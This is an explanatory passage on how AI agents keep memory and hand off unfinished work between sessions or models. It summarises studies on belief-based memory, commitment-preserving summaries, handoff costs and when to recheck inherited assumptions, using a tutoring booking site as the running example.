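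Liao and colleagues also tested how well BeliefMem recovers from errors. They picked 102 badly wrong entries in its memory and updated each one ten times with a random mix of correct and misleading evidence. BeliefMem ranked the right conclusion above the wrong one nearly twice as often as a memory that kept a single conclusion. The researchers supplied the correct evidence, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would look for it.

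### Why the probabilities need care

The probabilities in BeliefMem are a model's own estimates. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates aren't calibrated, so conclusions rated at 70% aren't necessarily right 70% of the time. The system also raises every new entry's probability to at least 0.7, so it would store even a rumour as fairly likely.

Suppose the teacher says she thinks all her students are in Madrid, and the model rates this as weak evidence, at 0.5. BeliefMem stores the conclusion at 0.7. Two more remarks of the same strength would raise it to 0.85 and then to about 0.93. That is reasonable if each remark adds something new, but the formula would also count repetitions of the first remark in later sessions as further support. Handoff notes are often repetitive, so a memory that counted them as evidence could raise its confidence in a conclusion that no one had checked.

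If a later message supports a rival conclusion, the old one drops straight to 0.25, however much support it had. On the booking site, a single mention of a student in Lisbon would be enough to cause this drop. The drop would be right in that case, but a mistaken remark could overturn a well-supported fact just as easily.

Singh's (2026) system Nous, described in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. When Singh replaced this with a rule that trusted the newest value, the score on part of LoCoMo was about the same (36.3 compared with 36.8). Singh's explanation is that LoCoMo rarely includes contradictory evidence from unreliable sources, so there is little for the probabilities to resolve.

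This seems to conflict with BeliefMem's large gains on the same benchmark, but both versions of Nous still showed the model every value encountered. Both studies may therefore support keeping alternatives visible, and differ on how much the probabilities add.

### Using hedges to judge reliability

Nous did much better once it had some indication of how far to trust each statement. Singh had a model rate the reliability of each one from its wording. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. In 60 invented scenarios where facts changed or people contradicted one another, Singh then measured how often each method found the current value:

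| Method | Four realistic kinds of scenario | Confident statements false, hedged ones true |
|---|---|---|
| Nous with reliability ratings | 100% | 0% |
| A model reading all the statements | 90% | 17% |
| Trusting the newest statement | 67% | 42% |

Singh wrote the realistic scenarios so that confident statements were usually right, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The results show that relying on hedges can help when people hedge the right things, but does harm when they don't. A memory store that removes hedges would leave a system like this with nothing to rate.

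Singh's rule can produce odd results with strongly hedged claims. It treats a statement's rating as the probability of seeing the statement if it were true, and divides the rest among the alternatives. If there are two equally likely possibilities, a statement rated 0.23 would lower the probability of what it asserts from 50% to 23%. If the teacher said "I think they're all in Madrid", the system would become less confident that they were. A written note can avoid this by keeping her words.

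Confident wording is also easy to fake. Singh wrote false statements in an authoritative style, and they received an average rating of 0.96. Singh's remedy is to cap each rating according to where the statement came from:

reliability = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

With this cap, 50 false statements from a low-trust source never overturned a fact that four trusted statements supported. Singh assigned the trust levels by hand. The protection disappeared when the false statements passed through a trusted tool, because the system then rated them by the tool instead of their real source.

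Codex's local compaction inserts its handoff summary as a user message, so a memory system that trusted user messages could trust the model's own guesses as much as the user's instructions. Recording who made each statement, and copying that into every later summary, would help prevent this.

The cap can also lower accuracy when a low-trust source is right. When Singh sent true corrections through such a source, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. On the booking site, a system that gave little weight to booking forms might ignore the Lisbon customer's address, which would be the best evidence it had.

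### Recording sources instead of scores

In *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) propose treating a summary as a set of commitments. A commitment is anything that could make a later response right or wrong. Each one has a type, such as a decision, constraint or open question, and a strength, such as "must", "may" or "rejected". It also has a reference to the original message, a confidence score and a rating of how much harm losing it would do.

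Someone can then check a summary item by item against a list of eight kinds of error, including a firm constraint that has become vague, a "no" that has disappeared, and a rejected option that has come back. The list doesn't include a provisional decision that has become firm, which is the error in the booking site's note. Comparing each item's strength before and after compression would still reveal it.

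They compared formats by compressing five short examples, each with 12 to 15 commitments:

| Format | Commitments kept | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Free prose | 61% | −68% |
| Structured prose | 100% | −24% |
| JSON (a standard data format) | 100% | +29% |
| Their own notation | 100% | −22% |

Trukhina and Vashkelis chose the commitments, wrote the compressed versions and scored them, so the perfect scores mostly show what a careful writer can do. They acknowledge this and recommend a stricter test, in which an independent model reconstructs the commitments from the compressed text alone. Well-organised sentences did as well as special notation at about the same length, which is the useful result for people writing notes.

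The confidence score measures whether the system extracted a commitment correctly, not whether the statement is true. For example, the booking model clearly wrote that it was assuming a single time zone. A system could be 96% confident that it had recorded this remark accurately even if nobody knew where the customers lived. If a note gives only "96%", readers may take it as the probability that the assumption is true.

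If the confidence score for an important item falls below 0.5, the system keeps the original message. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.7, it includes the relevant passage from the source. The thresholds are illustrative and nobody has tuned them, but the approach doesn't depend on the model judging its own certainty well.

The same idea works in an ordinary handoff note. A model may be poor at estimating whether it is 60% or 90% sure that all the customers are in Madrid. It should be easier for it to record that it made the assumption itself, raised the question in session one and never got an answer from the teacher.

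## When to reopen an inherited decision, and what that costs

Suppose the booking site's note did record that the teacher had never confirmed the single time zone. The model in session two would still have to decide whether to ask her before building the reminders. Asking one question takes little time, but the note might list dozens of other choices, and a model that questioned all of them would spend most of the session repeating finished work. It might also undo choices made for good reasons.

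### What it costs to work things out again

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much an account of earlier work helps a coding agent. They had Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, start on 75 real software bugs. They interrupted it after its first change to the code, after the next test or build result, and, if it got that far, after its first change in response to a failure. This produced 181 half-finished tasks.

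A new session, running Qwen or one of two other models, then took over each task. It always received the task description and the files as the first session left them. In three of the four conditions, it also received the full record, free-form notes, or notes with fixed headings that included "remaining uncertainty". The table gives the median number of events (model actions and tool results) and the share of tasks solved.

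| What the new session received | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 events, 46.4% | 49 events, 42.5% | 175 events, 34.3% |
| Files and full record | 41 events, 52.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 73 events, 49.2% |
| Files and free-form notes | 53 events, 51.4% | 33 events, 44.2% | 123 events, 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 events, 50.8% | 39 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

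Every kind of account reduced the work, by 20% to 59%. The reduction held when KC and Budathoki repeated some of the takeovers and when other models did the first part of the work. The effect on the number of tasks solved was smaller, and the gain from notes was clear only for Devstral. The event counts also exclude the work of writing the notes.

In 61 of the 181 cases, the code already passed the official tests when the interruption came, so the new session only had to leave it working. Devstral broke it in 14 of these cases when it had only the files, but in one when it also had free-form notes. Qwen and Gemma lost finished work in fewer cases, seven and three, so there was less for the notes to prevent. All these sessions had instructions to preserve changes that already satisfied the task. An agent can therefore overturn good work without meaning to question it, because it doesn't know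 why the code looks the way it does.

Some of the harm from lost context doesn't show up in success rates. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), Shuyu Liu gave agents ten linked tasks to finish within 24 turns. The agents could learn some of the rules only from failed attempts. Each model did the tasks once with its full history and once with only the most recent turns, about a fifth of the text.

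GPT-5.5 finished 80% of the tasks with the full history and 85% with the shortened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But it looked things up 64 times per run with the shortened history, compared with 21 with the full one. Lookups rose in all six comparisons, which covered three models and two types of task, and the increase was statistically clear in five.

The kind of information the agent lost mattered more than the amount. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 55 lookups with only the recent turns, but with a digest of observed facts that fitted the same length limit it made about 20, almost the same as with its full history. Shuyu Liu also tested restoring different kinds of facts to the shortened history. Restoring facts the agent could have looked up again, such as which task had to come first, roughly halved its tool calls. Restoring those that existed only in the history, such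 as why an attempt had failed, barely changed the number of calls but raised completion from 66% to 78%.

On the booking site, a later session could look up the time format, but not whether the teacher had approved it.

These results come from an invented planning task with ten runs per condition. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the same shortening caused no extra lookups, perhaps because an agent there can look at the room again. However, the agents completed only about a tenth of the household tasks, so that comparison provides little evidence about how shortening affects task completion.

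### When the inherited history gets in the way

The case for starting afresh is strongest when a better model takes over. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through 500 software bugs. They used a weaker and a stronger model from each of two companies: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol. The model that took over always kept the edited files, but it didn't always see the history behind them. These are the shares of tasks solved:

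| | Stronger takes over, Claude | Stronger takes over, GPT | Weaker takes over, Claude | Weaker takes over, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% | 54.6% | 63.6% |
| Takeover with files and full history | 69.2% | 67.5% | 65.6% | 81.0% |
| Takeover with files only | 72.4% | 79.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The stronger models did better when they didn't see the weaker models' history, though the weaker models benefited from seeing the stronger models' history. Ganz and colleagues suggest that a weaker model's wrong turns may "anchor" the stronger one. A long, untidy history might also be distracting, and the pass rates don't separate the two explanations.

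For the Claude pair, throwing away the files too was even better. Abandoning the weaker model's attempt and restarting with the stronger one cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full history. For the GPT pair, restarting cost $0.51, compared with $0.36 for continuing. The researchers calculated the restart figures from separate runs and assumed that a restarted model solves as many tasks as it does alone, which seems fair because it inherits nothing.

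*Handoff Debt* fits this pattern. Devstral solved the fewest tasks from the files alone and gained the most from Qwen's record. A project that moves to a stronger model therefore has more reason to re-examine the old model's choices than one that moves to a cheaper model.

However, the new model still received a written description of each bug, so dropping the history lost few instructions. On the booking site, the teacher's wishes are spread through the conversation, so a model that ignored the history would lose them along with the bad assumption.

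An agent can also start fresh and keep a record of earlier work. *NavHarness* (2026) describes agents that search for targets in physical spaces. Those that began a new conversation for each task succeeded 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.9% for those that continued one long conversation. But the full system also keeps a separate memory of earlier tasks, and removing that memory lowered one measure of success by 14.7 points.

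Continuing can use many extra tokens too. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), coding agents left a task for other work and then returned to it. The resumed work alone used 1.41 to 2.95 times as many tokens as doing the whole task without a break. One likely reason is that the history of the other work was still in the context.

### How much history to pass on

Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, compared several ways of describing the same unfinished work. Their main test has 739 invented tasks, such as handling an order or keeping a project brief up to date. Each task has between 8 and 17 requirements, and a model passes only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.4 was the only model they tested with every format:

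| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| The most recent part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| A summary in prose | 42.8% |
| A structured list of facts, commitments, past actions and remaining work | 52.1% |
| The full history | 57.9% |
| The expected final state, as a reference | 85.3% |

To make the transcript extract, summary and structured list the same length, Li and colleagues had to cut 284 of the summaries short, which put the summaries at a disadvantage. When they compared the structured list only with uncut summaries written from the same sources, it still scored about three points higher on average.

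The result is less certain across models. All six models passed more tasks with the structured list than with the recent transcript. But when the researchers added a requirement about reporting an order's status, five of them passed fewer tasks with the list than with the transcript. Most of those reversals could be due to chance. The result was clearer in a separate test on 300 software problems, where all six models located the relevant code better with the structured list.

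Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 failed 42% of the tasks, so keeping everything doesn't guarantee that a model will work out what currently holds. Models also occasionally repeat work that the note clearly lists as done. In 19 of the order tasks, both the structured list and the recent transcript showed that a customer's address had already been changed. A model changed it again in two of the 114 runs with the list and in none of the runs with the transcript.

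The benchmark offers little guidance on when to reopen a decision, because its scoring favours continuity. Eight of the 17 requirements in the conversation tasks test whether the model keeps earlier choices. The simulated user changes some facts, and the model has to adopt the changes, but no task requires it to judge whether an earlier choice was a mistake.

### Finishing a task without reconsidering it

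Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, make continuity an explicit rule. In their example, an agent has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The user confirms invoice INV-42 and the payment goes through, but another model takes over before the receipt is sent. That model must not pay again or switch to a different invoice, and it must not report success until the receipt arrives.

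They call this *residual completion*. If s is the current state, F is the fixed progress and O is the set of obligations still open, then a continuation σ must satisfy:

Exec(σ; s) ∧ Preserve(σ; F) ∧ Complete(σ; O)

The plan must be possible to carry out from the current state, leave the fixed progress (F) unchanged, and finish everything that remains. F contains the choices already accepted, such as the invoice number, and the effects that a trusted receipt confirms, such as the payment.

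The method has three stages:

1. Before the new model proposes anything, the system writes and freezes a contract that lists F and O.
2. The new model proposes a plan for all the remaining work, where possible by practising on a copy.
3. A checking program rejects any plan that omits an obligation or repeats a completed action. It then counts each obligation as met only when a live receipt confirms it.

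In tests on five benchmarks, GPT-5.4-mini began each task and GPT-5.5 finished the harder ones this way. Together they averaged 70.8%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.5 alone, at about 35% of the cost. When GPT-5.5 took over at the same points without the method, the average was 58.9% and the total cost rose from $38.80 to $68.82. This is good evidence for continuing from existing work on tasks of this type.

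The method depends on a complete contract, and an audit found that the contracts missed 6 of 68 required changes. It also depends on the quality of the work it preserves. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol finished them, the pair scored five points lower than Sol alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker start.

They state that the method preserves supported commitments without re-evaluating whether they were desirable. This suits a payment, because the money has gone even if INV-42 was the wrong invoice. The remedy is a refund, which is a new action for the user to approve.

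Applying the same principle to the booking site could entrench the mistake. The teacher never confirmed local time, so it doesn't belong among the accepted choices. But the code that stores local time exists, and a file record would prove it. A system that protected this code as finished work would build the reminders and the missed-lesson fee on top of it, even though the file record doesn't show where the students live. Deng and colleagues didn't test software projects, so this is a possible risk of extending their method to them.

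The two cases differ in who approved the choice and whether anyone can still undo it. The user confirmed the invoice, and nobody can undo the payment. The teacher never confirmed the time format, and it can still be changed, though the change takes more work with every feature that uses it.

### A rule for deciding what to check

A simple way to choose is to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of looking for it. Checking is worthwhile when

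p × L > c

where p is the chance that the assumption is wrong, L is the cost of finding out later, and c is the cost of checking now.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that some of the teacher's students live in another time zone. Checking now would take half an hour, and finding out after the billing feature is finished would mean ten hours of repairs. The expected repair time without checking is 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours, four times as long as the check, so the model should ask. If only a calendar page used the lesson times, and fixing it would take one hour, the expected repair time would be 0.2 hours, and the model could reasonably carry on. With a 20% chance and a half-hour check, asking saves time on average when the repairs would take more than two and a half hours.

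The rule slightly overstates the benefit of checking, because finding a mistake today also leaves something to repair. If N is the cost of repairing it now, then waiting adds only L − N, and the more exact rule is

p × (L − N) > c

The table uses invented figures for the booking site, with p at 20% and c at half an hour.

| When the model could check | Repair now (N) | Repair later (L) | p × L | p × (L − N) |
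|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session one, with only a calendar page planned | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 0.2 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Before building reminders | 0.5 hours | 4 hours | 0.8 hours | 0.7 hours |
| Before building billing | 4 hours | 10 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| After billing, with nothing else planned | 10 hours | 11 hours | 2.2 hours | 0.2 hours |

Both versions support asking before the reminders and again before billing, but their results differ in the last row. By then most of the damage is done, so a check saves little further programming. If the site is in use, though, L should also include the harm to customers, which grows every week with more ambiguous bookings and perhaps more unfair fees, and could easily justify the half hour.

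It is therefore most useful to check a choice just before something new depends on it, which may not be at the start of a session. If the model asked in passing during the first session and got no reply, it should ask again before it builds the reminders.

The model doesn't need a precise value for p, which helps because models' probability estimates are often poor. With ten hours at stake and a half-hour check, the break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 10, or 5%, so the model only has to judge whether the assumption is more than 5% likely to be wrong. A choice with a 1% chance of error and the same stakes isn't worth checking, and most choices in a long note may well be like that.

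The check must also be able to find the mistake. A check that would catch it only half the time has half the benefit of one that always would. Rereading the booking site's code for half an hour would be useless here because it couldn't reveal the mistake.

A model can check an assumption without reopening the design. If the teacher replies that everyone lives in Madrid, local time stays, and the model can record her answer so that nobody has to ask her again in later sessions. Comparing local time with UTC again would take much longer and might still not show where the students live.

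### Checks at the start of a session

Before it starts work, the model can restate the assumptions it has inherited: "The site assumes that all your students are in your time zone, that lessons last an hour, and that you take payment in euros. Is any of that wrong?" The teacher can then correct assumptions she couldn't otherwise see. No published experiment seems to have measured how many mistakes this catches.

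A long list could easily go unanswered, as the model's remark about time zones did in session one. A single question about the assumption that the most work depends on is harder to miss, and by the rule above it should also save the most. To find that assumption, the model needs a record of what depends on what. This procedure also seems to be untested.

gzkit's *Agent Session Handoff Obligations* includes a similar step. Before new work, the agent must acknowledge how old the note is, how many earlier notes it follows and what the first next step is. The list has no place for inherited assumptions, but a project could add one.

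Testing claims against the files or a second source has better support, from two cases in which the check covered the point in doubt. In Kwon's experiment, models that could compare a false memory with an accurate staff directory made no mistakes. *NavHarness* checks an agent's claim to have finished a task before recording it, and 90.7% of its records were accurate, compared with 82.6% when it accepted every claim.

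There is less evidence that general instructions to verify help. KC and Budathoki told every new session to treat the notes as history and "not ground truth", to verify important claims, and to avoid starting again unless the existing changes were clearly wrong. Because every session received these instructions, the experiment couldn't measure their effect. When the researchers read some of the runs, they still found sessions that took an unproductive approach because they trusted the earlier agent's interpretation.

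Recorded doubt may have helped with one bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, where only the session with structured notes succeeded. The notes described the problem, the relevant test and what was uncertain about the partial fix, which gave the session an obvious place to start checking. In another task, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the session using them failed, while the sessions with the full record or free-form notes succeeded.

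Age limits are easier to enforce. gzkit's rules require human verification after 72 hours and recommend writing a new note after seven days. Changes to the project can move a note into a stricter category sooner. No one has published measurements of these rules' effect.

The number of changes since a note was written may be a better guide to whether it needs rechecking than the number of days. A note about an untouched project can still be accurate after a month, while 40 code changes in an afternoon could make one out of date by evening. Those changes might also add work that depends on an old assumption, so a mistake found later would be harder to fix.

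gzkit also makes each note link to the one before it. A session that doubts an entry can follow the links back to the note where the choice first appeared, where the words "for now" are most likely to have survived.
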